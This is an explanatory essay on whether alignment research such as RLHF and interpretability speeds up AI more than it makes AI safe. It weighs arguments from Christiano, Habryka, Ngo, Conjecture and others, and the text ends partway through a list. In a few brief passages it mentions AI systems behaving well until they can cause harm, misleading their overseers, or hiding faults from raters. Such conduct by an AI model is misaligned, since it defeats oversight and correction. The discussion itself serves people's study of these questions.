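# Deciding whether alignment research speeds up AI more than it helps: open debate, biased judgement and the ethics of holding back

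## What does it mean for alignment research to speed up AI?

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or work on a task for days without help. Many alignment researchers entered the field because they fear that an AI system more capable than people, and pursuing the wrong goals, could do irreversible harm, up to human extinction. But they experiment on the same kinds of systems as other AI researchers, and a method that makes a system easier to direct often makes it more useful too. Alignment research can therefore help bring about dangerous AI sooner. People who share the fear of such AI disagree about what a researcher should do in that position.

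Both definitions classify work by its purpose, but its effects may be quite different, and some people doubt that the two labels suit research at all. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Defining alignment research* (2024), argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems, and that using them to sort research projects causes problems. Important discoveries tend to connect several subjects, often in ways nobody sees until the work is well under way. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since that depends on how hard they think alignment is. And most work in machine learning improves performance on some narrow task, so on Ngo's account it belongs under neither heading. The pseudonymous writer 307th, in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* (2023), points out that people outside the circle of those who worry about AI just call capabilities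 research "AI research".

### An example: reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first train a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 to predict what comes next in a very large collection of writing. Continuing a web page is a different task from answering a question honestly, and early models often ignored instructions or made things up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model further to produce outputs that people rate highly.

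*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 in three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, many from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Second, the contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train another network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Third, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

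The resulting model, InstructGPT, behaved better than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the source text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test of truthfulness, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. When told to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement in social bias.

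It was also a better product. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had much the same preferences, so the model was not merely fitting the tastes of those who had.

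RLHF increased the model's usefulness more than its knowledge. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and the team largely reversed the loss by mixing some of the original kind of training back in. Whether the overall change counts as a gain in capability depends partly on how capability is defined, but a customer who wants a summary has little use for a model that could write one but rambles instead. People disagree about how much RLHF sped up the development of AI.

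Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, raises the same difficulty. Anyone who has a copy of a network can read its internal numbers, but can't tell from them alone why it gave a particular answer. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts or steps of reasoning. They hope, for instance, to notice when a model is deceiving its users. Ngo observes that the same knowledge can be used to get more capable behaviour from a model, for example through activation steering, in which an engineer alters a network's internal signals while it runs. This argument is about what the techniques could do, so it carries less weight than a measured effect like InstructGPT's.

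### Externality, acceleration and differential progress

A capabilities externality is the gain in AI capability that a safety project causes as a side effect. The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). A researcher improving an existing model might raise its score on a safety measure without changing its general abilities, or might raise both, in which case the added general ability is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika give learning from human preferences as an example, because "users prefer smarter models". Truthfulness is another of their examples, since a model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, which also makes it more capable. It can also become more truthful by being better calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or more honest, so that it asserts only what it holds to be true. They advise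 researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which dangerously capable AI exists. People often confuse it with the externality, which concerns a model rather than a date. Suppose a safety team discovers a training trick that a rival laboratory would have found four months later. On the simplest estimate, the trick brings the date forward by four months at most, and perhaps not at all if the supply of computer chips was limiting progress. A modest technical gain could have a larger effect if it made a product so popular that investment in AI rose sharply. The effect that matters is counterfactual, meaning the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate the effect, and they disagree about how to do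 so and about whether blanket rules would serve better than estimates.

Safety work is usually judged by differential progress, which means advancing safety by more than one advances the danger. Almost no one asks that it have no effect on capabilities. The idea goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of the ways in which humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans can be broken, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the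 hazards of the others. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered a development that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral, at least for security.

In the same section of the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies most worth promoting, so he was not arguing for slower AI. He wrote that superintelligence had its own dangers, but that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway, and that getting it early would help reduce other risks.

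Later writers narrowed the idea from whole technologies to single projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom's paper when they ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and they suggest that the more cautious avoid capabilities externalities as far as they can. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of the tests that researchers use to measure safety, asks developers not to claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress, because some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, and a better score may reflect only that general advance. The idea is harder to apply to single projects. A government can fund vaccines and forbid biological weapons because they are different products, but a single alignment experiment may advance both safety and capabilities, and there is no agreed unit for comparing the two effects.

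### Why lost time counts as a cost

For people who fear advanced AI, speeding it up matters because it leaves less time to prepare. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to 307th, describes time as one factor in safety, since a later arrival leaves longer for technical research and perhaps for better institutions and laws. Hiring more people cannot fully make up for lost years, because some research depends on earlier results and legislation takes time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of misaligned AI leading to catastrophe should consider it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards such systems, and that any exception needs an overwhelming case.

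Others who take the danger seriously doubt that developing advanced AI sooner is always worse. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from the research group AI Impacts, lists several of their reasons. Faster work now might make progress smoother, or might force it to be slower later. Safety research may also be most valuable just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers can study very similar ones, in which case years lost early on would matter little. The first reason often reflects a worry about an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as spare computing power, that someone could later exploit in a sudden jump. If researchers hold back for five years while chips keep getting cheaper, whoever resumes the work may advance a long way at once, giving everyone else less warning.

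A different objection is that delay also costs lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a well-aligned superintelligence might cure. He begins with a deliberately crude model. Suppose that people now alive have on average 40 years left, and that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching then lengthens the average remaining life if

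(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That comparison is between launching at once and never launching. When Bostrom allows the risk to fall as safety research goes on, waiting becomes worthwhile in many cases where the risk starts out high, though usually for less than ten years. Delay still does harm in his model, even when it is worthwhile overall. The result also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers people who already exist and sets aside the future generations that an extinction would prevent. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a judgement of what is best all things considered would have to include other important factors. For people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, an earlier date mostly means earlier medicines and higher incomes.

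### Three separate decisions

Someone who worries that an alignment project might speed up AI has to decide whether to do the project, whether to publish the results, and whether to explain the choice in public. Arguments about acceleration often treat these as one decision. For example, 307th uses the phrase "individual withdrawal" to cover both a person's choice to avoid AI work and their choice to leave results unpublished, when they make these choices so as not to speed AI up.

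Researchers can easily do alignment work without publishing it. Byrnes holds that interpretability researchers should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of doing a piece of research, and then weigh those of publishing it. He gives the example of an idea that, if correct, others are bound to discover on the way to building very capable AI. He would keep thinking about it privately and discuss it openly once someone else had. The decision to publish also comes later, when the researcher knows the findings and no longer has to guess at them. Byrnes grants that withholding work has a drawback, because alignment researchers make better and faster progress when they share freely, and the unpublished part may be the part that others need.

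A team can explain its choice without publishing the research. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on alignment, announced that most of its results would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default". Outsiders could then criticise the policy without seeing the results. A team can also publish a method in full without saying whether it might hasten dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report capabilities externalities next to their safety results, which would make some explanation a part of publishing. Sometimes explaining why a finding is dangerous would itself reveal too much about the finding. Such a finding is an information hazard, which means true information whose spread could cause harm. People disagree about how far this possibility justifies secrecy.

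### The main answers

Five answers recur in the debate, and some people combine them.

- Some worried people withdraw from AI work, partly in the belief, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has voiced, that those who enter the field to help mostly end up advancing capabilities.
- Byrnes favours case-by-case weighing, in which a researcher judges each project and each publication on its own costs and benefits instead of following a blanket rule.
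- 307th would have most people largely disregard acceleration and ask only how they can reduce the risk from AI.
- Others, as MIRI did, carry on with the research but keep findings secret unless they see a particular benefit to safety in releasing them.
- A more sceptical answer is to stop justifying research by its predicted marginal effects, and Ngo comes close to it when he proposes choosing projects by their character, with preference for those that study worst-case failures or seek a scientific understanding of how models think.

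## Did earlier alignment research do more to speed up AI than to make it safe?

RLHF is the most debated case because OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of money into AI after its release in November 2022. Several of the researchers who developed RLHF did so because they feared dangerous AI. In a smaller case, the designers of a new kind of language model borrowed from interpretability research, which studies how existing models work.

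### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Since 2015 he has thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it towards the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought the approach would fail simply because human judgements cost too much to train on, so they were not interested in the deeper problems. Christiano wanted to get the basic method working so that people would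 start to address those problems.

The early experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. A 2017 prototype with language models did not look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, a colleague who thought language models were the most important place to study alignment, started a larger team in 2018 and finished its first RLHF project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over. Some of the team then began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

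Christiano sees several benefits in working on RLHF. Researchers learn more about how it will eventually fail by building it and watching than by arguing about it. More ambitious proposals use the same parts. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and training still depends on learning from an expensive overseer. Alignment researchers who avoided everything that makes AI useful might also end up doing no engineering, which would leave them badly placed to implement a better idea later.

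He gives several reasons for thinking the harm was small. He argues that RLHF did not matter much to AI companies' income in early 2023 because imitation learning, which means training a model to copy good answers, worked nearly as well. RLHF would matter more over time, but by then somebody else would almost certainly have developed it. He also argues that safety researchers are a small group who are not trying to speed AI up, so their accidental contribution is probably a small part of total progress unless the details of a case show otherwise. He adds that RLHF makes models more useful without adding much to the abilities that make AI dangerous, and that avoiding it would have created an overhang.

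In a footnote he added much later, Christiano said he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

These arguments are hard to combine, because if other people were about to develop RLHF anyway, they were also about to deliver its safety benefits. Christiano answers that developing RLHF early let the next stage of alignment research start early. By his own account, though, that stage was slow to come. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in model size. He says the most compelling argument against his work's impact is that alignment researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile worked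 on methods suited to small models.

### Habryka's reply: ChatGPT and the race

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Christiano's essay that he was very confused by it, given how recently ChatGPT had come out. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which he guessed amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Habryka had been saying for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had doubted this because capabilities researchers would already have been working on RLHF if it were true. Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to arrive sooner or later, and that he had worked on it before it was commercially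 important.

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and because the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. As evidence he cited comparisons of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which showed only a modest gain from RLHF in the later one. Another participant pointed out that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the earlier model had learned to imitate whichever of its outputs human reviewers rated highest. Human ratings had therefore shaped both models, so the comparison measures what the last step of RLHF adds and is little help in judging what language models would have been like without any training on human ratings.

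Habryka's counterexample was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically that he called it economically unviable. He believed, based on another writer's guess, that Microsoft had trained it with the next best alternative to RLHF. One reply was that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not. Habryka found this plausible but remained sceptical. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because the claim about how it was trained is a guess.

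They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano named John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, and said Schulman would obviously have done "this or something else equally good". Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and might have stayed away if Christiano had argued forcefully that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. He thought an RLHF team at another company with no ties to Christiano would be a more convincing example. Christiano doubted that Schulman, who "wants to make useful stuff", would have stayed away.

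They disagreed less on the numbers than their language suggested. Habryka put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano was probably happy to accept the figure on that broad definition. Christiano guessed that OpenAI would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, by one to four weeks if it had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. He expected the money that ChatGPT attracted to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and he gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than the average estimate suggests.

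Both ranges describe the whole release of ChatGPT. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of the release's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Working out what alignment researchers added would also require subtracting what other people would have done without them, which neither man attempted. Christiano's "few days" covers only his own part, so it does not directly contradict Habryka's figure. Habryka also worried about an effect not measured in weeks: he expected regulation to become much harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to the race.

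### What the InstructGPT comparison measured

The contractors' preference for the smallest InstructGPT over the far larger GPT-3 seems to bear directly on the dispute. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have, so for OpenAI's customers, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. Training the largest InstructGPT also took less than 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3.

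Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026), his history of alignment research inside the leading AI companies, that the comparison undermines Christiano's claim that supervised learning on good dialogues would have done "nearly as well". But he mistakenly describes the larger model as one that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on example answers. It was the original GPT-3, with no such training. The study did include a supervised model with 175 billion parameters as the baseline for scoring the others, and Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT beat it about 73% of the time. That is a clear win for RLHF over supervised training and counts against Christiano's claim, but the effect is much smaller than the hundredfold figure suggests.

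Ngo reports a separate objection from Beth Barnes, founder of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. She thinks the result is probably overfitted. OpenAI had trained the model on its contractors' ratings and then asked contractors to judge it, so the model may have learned to please those particular people.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the model had only learned the tastes of individual contractors. They showed its answers to contractors who had supplied no training data. They also divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested how well these predicted the preferences of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, only slightly lower than the 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. This is fairly good evidence that the model had not just learned individual tastes, but it could still have learned tastes that contractors share. The new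 contractors came through the same hiring firms as the old ones, and people paid to compare answers may like different things from customers who have to use them.

Ngo at first wrote that the objection did not change his point much, but when a reader asked why, he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still complained of a lack of candour, because Christiano had co-authored the InstructGPT paper but assessed RLHF's effects without mentioning this result. In a later footnote, Christiano did not address this, but repeated his belief that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a model compared with the training methods that would have been used instead.

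### Ngo's history of three companies

Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a history that covers much more than RLHF. He argues that people who said they were working on safety played leading roles in building language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, until "alignment research" meant little as a separate category.

According to Ngo, Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in significant part by arguing that alignment research needed stronger models. Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, gave his reasons at the time to the journalist Karen Hao. He wanted a language model that could have a meaningful conversation with people about their values and learn from their feedback. The writer Sebastian Mallaby names Christiano, along with Amodei and Irving, as favouring aggressive scaling, but Ngo says Christiano told him that he had not supported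 scaling up GPT-2. Ngo had also criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describes how language models improve as they grow. He retracted this after one reader pointed out that the paper had waited about six months for publication and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

ChatGPT's other predecessor was WebGPT, a project that let GPT models browse the internet. Schulman was working on it in 2021, the year Ngo joined OpenAI. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, roughly on the theory that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and says this persuaded several researchers motivated by alignment to join. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code and drew on ideas from InstructGPT. An unnamed researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus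 the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF, and OpenAI dropped only the unreliable browsing. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalls telling the people involved at the time that the safety argument was obviously not a good one.

DeepMind paid little attention to the first GPT models until Irving arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and he went on to lead work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had not expected the method to work, but Ngo quotes him as later saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis had a strong commercial reason to notice if imitation would have worked instead, so his remark is some evidence against Christiano's view. Irving has since left for the UK government's AI Security Institute. He wrote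 that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He still thinks the arguments that the benefits outweigh the risks are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Its justification was that capable language models now existed, so researchers should try to align them directly instead of working on small or theoretical problems. Ngo objects that Anthropic had no assistant that needed aligning and was inventing one. He grants that the company did not release its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT, and he admires its early interpretability research. But Christiano, Irving and others had presented RLHF as a first step towards better ways of supervising AI, and Ngo thinks the next step largely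 never came.

This history weakens the part of Christiano's defence that relies on the likelihood that others would soon have developed RLHF. Habryka had asked for an example of a team without ties to Christiano. Sparrow's team does not qualify, since Irving had led the same team at OpenAI, and neither does Anthropic, since many of its staff, as Habryka noted, had come from OpenAI. The people most likely to do the work if Christiano did not were largely colleagues who shared his worries and could likewise argue that he would do it if they did not. His defence is therefore more convincing for him alone than for alignment researchers as a group. Companies with no interest in safety would still have had strong reasons to make language models follow instructions, and RLHF cost little to add. If every worried researcher had stayed away, ChatGPT or something like it would probably have come later,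 but nobody has established how much later.

Ngo says he cannot reliably judge consequences on a global scale, so he does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world. He is confident, however, that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. He thinks many of these people ended up working against their goals because they reasoned wishfully about their own impact.

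### What did the acceleration buy?

The benefits are as disputed as the costs. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, but it produced much more toxic text when asked to. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. Some critics say that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid whatever looks bad to a rater, while leaving faults the rater can't see. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce, especially those in which a model misleads the people overseeing it.

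Sam Marks answered Ngo in the comments under *What just happened?*. He leads the Anthropic team that works on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, and he described himself as probably a central example of the people Ngo would want to persuade. Marks found one argument for rethinking his career compelling. The argument was that he is following much the same policy as Christiano did, that this policy made things worse, and that he should therefore change it. He accepted the comparison with Christiano and did not claim that his own work would turn out differently, so the argument depended on whether the earlier work had made things worse.

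Marks agreed that many of Ngo's examples of acceleration seemed right, and he thought Ngo had explained well why the overhang arguments now look bad or half-baked. What he missed was a careful analysis of the benefits, which Ngo seemed to treat as close to nothing. Alignment research will almost inevitably help to sell AI, in Marks's view, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Showing that it did so is therefore far from decisive. He went on to describe how today's AI could have been worse:

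- It could be doing a great deal of damage. Marks thinks current systems are capable of this and mostly refrain, with some help from safeguards.
- It could work without producing a readable text that roughly narrates its thinking, which people can now monitor.
- It could be good only at tasks with a measurable result, such as making money, and nearly useless for investigating how AI behaves or for helping with alignment.

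These are real advantages, but listing them does not show who deserves the credit. Marks thinks all three probably exist largely because companies built AI out of language models. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected and attributed most of that to luck. Marks accepted that there had been plenty of luck, and that one has to separate it from the effects of safety work.

If the choice of language models does deserve the credit, it may also have done the most harm, by speeding up AI. Christiano told Habryka that the main argument for a negative impact was that safety-motivated people had helped to train language models at all, and that RLHF mattered less. At DeepMind, some people argued at the time that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that they meant it, since alignment researchers at all three companies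 scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning to them. They may have been right anyway, but anyone who thinks so has to count the same decision as both a benefit and an acceleration.

Raemon, a regular LessWrong writer who joined the discussion, doubted that commercially useful safety work helps much, because companies will eventually fix obvious faults that stop them from selling a product. If alignment researchers fix such a fault two years early, and the next generation of AI also arrives two years early, the world gains no extra time to use the solution and loses two years for thinking about the problems that companies ignore. Raemon allowed for exceptions, some of which depend on company culture or the political situation. The argument is strongest for work like InstructGPT, which made the model both safer and easier to sell. It applies less to research that reveals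 something about how AI goes wrong, if companies would have been slow to investigate.

RLHF research did produce some knowledge of that sort. A follow-up study on summarising text measured how far one could train a model to score well on a reward model before the results got worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and usually criticises this kind of research severely, was happy that the team had foreseen and measured the breakdown, which he called unprecedented at the time. When a reader told Ngo about this, he said it might move him a little from thinking the work had gone predictably badly towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet.

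### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

The interpretability case is much smaller, and some of it comes with exact numbers. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every token (a word or piece of a word) with the tokens before it. This works well, but the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model avoids the comparisons by keeping a running summary of what it has read. At step *i* it combines the previous summary *x* with the new input *u*, and computes an output *y*:

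*xᵢ* = **A***xᵢ₋₁* + **B***uᵢ*

*yᵢ* = **C***xᵢ* + **D***uᵢ*

The model learns the matrices **A**, **B**, **C** and **D** in training. The computation it needs grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but before 2022 these models were clearly worse than Transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why and proposed a new design, H3.

Fu and colleagues looked for the cause with two small tests. In the induction-head test, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must answer "2" when it next sees "a". The idea that such tests matter came from interpretability research by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, who argued that the ability to do tasks of this kind accounts for most of a Transformer's capacity to learn from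 its prompt. Existing state space models did badly on the tests, so Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare tokens across a sequence.

H3 supplies both by joining two state space models and multiplying signals together. In the example above, the first model keeps track of the most recent tokens. When "2" arrives, the layer can therefore detect that "a" came just before it, and lets the "2" through. The second model stores the "2" for the rest of the sequence, and when "a" appears again, a second multiplication releases it as the answer. The table gives the scores on the two tests, then the perplexity of larger versions of the same designs on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

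| Model | Induction head (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap. Interpretability had helped to identify what to improve, but it did not supply the whole design. Fu and colleagues took the multiplication from linear attention, an existing cheaper form of attention, and they cite different research for the associative-recall test. H3's lead over Gated State Spaces also nearly vanished in the best-performing versions, which added two attention layers to each model. The hybrid H3 reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the Transformer but only slightly better than the 19.8 of the hybrid Gated State Spaces. Fu and colleagues scaled this hybrid H3 up to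 2.7 billion parameters, where it beat Transformers of the same size on a majority of tasks in a standard set.

H3 influenced some later work. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of the family of models from the early S4 to the later Mamba, credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention. It also traces later software for running such models efficiently back to FlashConv, the H3 paper's method for computing quickly on graphics chips. But FlashConv came from hardware research and owed nothing obvious to interpretability. Interpretability contributed the diagnosis, and according to the survey, the main limitation remaining after H3 was a different one, that these models processed every token by the same fixed rule. H3 was a useful step in one line of research, but nothing in this record shows that it brought dangerous AI any closer.

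### Why neither case gives a clean estimate

OpenAI released ChatGPT only once and changed several things at the same time, including the training, the interface and the audience. So nobody can observe how the public would have received a version trained only on good dialogues, or when another company would have produced a comparable chatbot. The safety benefits are even harder to measure, because acceleration can at least be estimated in weeks.

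The technical gain from H3 is easy to measure, but its dependence on alignment research and its effect on AI timelines are harder to establish. Fu and colleagues might have come up with the same tests without Olsson's work, since researchers already used associative recall. We also cannot work out from a few points of perplexity in a small model how much sooner advanced AI will arrive.

Both cases also became known because they had visible effects. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague that studies the alignment of complex systems, says that in early 2023 the group discussed several promising ways to get more out of language models and wrote nothing about them. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote in his reply to Ngo. Such decisions leave little trace, as do the many alignment projects that had no effect on capabilities, so two well-known cases are weak evidence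 of how often alignment research speeds AI up.

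## How can the effect of a single project be estimated?

The dispute over RLHF concerns past work, but a researcher choosing a new project has to judge its effects in advance. In a reply to Byrnes under *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, 307th wrote that most people would do far more good if they "completely struck" from their thinking the worry that something "will advance timelines", meaning that it will speed up AI.

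Byrnes thought this was confused. On Byrnes's view, if getting AI earlier does no harm, 307th should argue for that directly, and most of the essay is irrelevant. If it does harm, people should count that harm even when it is small. Some projects bring dangerous AI forward by a tiny amount and improve safety a lot, others do the reverse, and people who have decided not to think about whether their work speeds up AI can't tell them apart. 307th answered that the essay took no position on how much slowing AI down is worth. It claimed that people were giving up too much to slow AI down, on almost any view of what that is worth.

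That is a claim about relative size, so a blanket rule based on it also needs an estimate, made once for all projects instead of separately for each. In the same discussion, 307th said the claim rests partly on the beliefs that aligning AI will probably not be very hard, that the work will look much like ordinary AI research, and that the leading companies do more good than harm. 307th added that a small chance of being wrong about this would not change the conclusion. But someone who thinks that alignment is very hard, and that most work on current models does little for it, could use the same reasoning to reach the opposite rule.

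Byrnes calls weighing each case "super annoying and stressful" and expects never to know whether he decides correctly. Another commenter suggested that people early in their careers need not worry much about accidental gains in capability, because the worry could paralyse them, but should take more care as they advance. That would at least concentrate the effort on the people whose work is most likely to make a difference.

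### How strong must the case be?

In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (February 2023), the alignment company Conjecture argued that capabilities research needs an overwhelming case, partly by comparing it with theft. Most people accept that stealing is sometimes necessary, but they want much better evidence than a plausible argument. Conjecture thinks capabilities research calls for similar suspicion because it brings so much money and prestige that people will find arguments for it sooner than arguments against it.

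It also points out that any one group can push capabilities forward without asking the others. As an invented example, suppose ten groups could each release a harmful advance, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Each group would therefore have to be much more careful than if it were the only one able to release the advance.

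Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, disliked this approach. He wanted people to argue that the harm outweighs the benefit, instead of asserting it and then discussing the burden of proof. He also doubted that alignment researchers feel the incentives Conjecture described, since in his experience their colleagues encourage them to work on safety.

In his replies, Christiano distinguished between deliberately advancing AI to make it safer, for example so that cautious companies have more influence, and doing safety research that has side effects. He thought deliberate advancement was a far bigger issue, and Conjecture answered that it was mainly worried about that too. It had a separate policy on hazardous information to deal with side effects. The demand for an overwhelming case therefore applies most naturally to someone who wants to build a stronger model to study it. If people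 applied it to every possible side effect, very little alignment research could go ahead.

Christiano wrote that the side effect of accelerating AI "just doesn't seem like a major consideration when picking safety projects". If two topics were otherwise equal, he would still choose the one that accelerates AI less. He told Conjecture that its argument needed numbers.

### An inequality and an invented example

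A simple way to put numbers on a project is to say that it is worth doing if

*q* × *b* > *d* × *r*

Here *q* is the chance that the project succeeds, and *b* is how much the risk of catastrophe falls if it does. *d* is the number of days by which the project is expected to bring dangerous AI forward, and *r* is the risk added by each of those days. The total added risk does not depend on *q*, because a project that fails to make AI safer may still produce a useful training trick.

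In this invented example, a team gives its project a 10% chance of success, and success would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage point, so the expected benefit is 0.01 point. The team expects the project to bring dangerous AI forward by one day. It believes that losing a month adds 0.5 point of risk, or about 0.017 point a day. The added risk is larger than the expected benefit, so the project would raise risk overall. If it brought dangerous AI forward by only 0.3 of a day, the added risk would be 0.005 point and the project would lower risk overall.

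The two sides balance at 0.6 of a day, a little over 14 hours. Nobody can predict the arrival of advanced AI to within a year, let alone measure a change of 14 hours. The other terms are also guesses, and their errors multiply. If each of the four terms is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the comparison will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. In the example, the harm exceeded the benefit by less than a factor of two, so the team has learned very little about whether to go ahead. The method is more useful for the lopsided cases that Byrnes described. A team can also use it to find out which of its guesses matter most.

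### How much of AI progress comes from safety research?

Christiano made a related estimate for the whole field, using three quantities:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He suggested 1% or 10%, depending on who counts.
- *B* is how much they speed up capabilities when they ignore side effects, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
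- *C* is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

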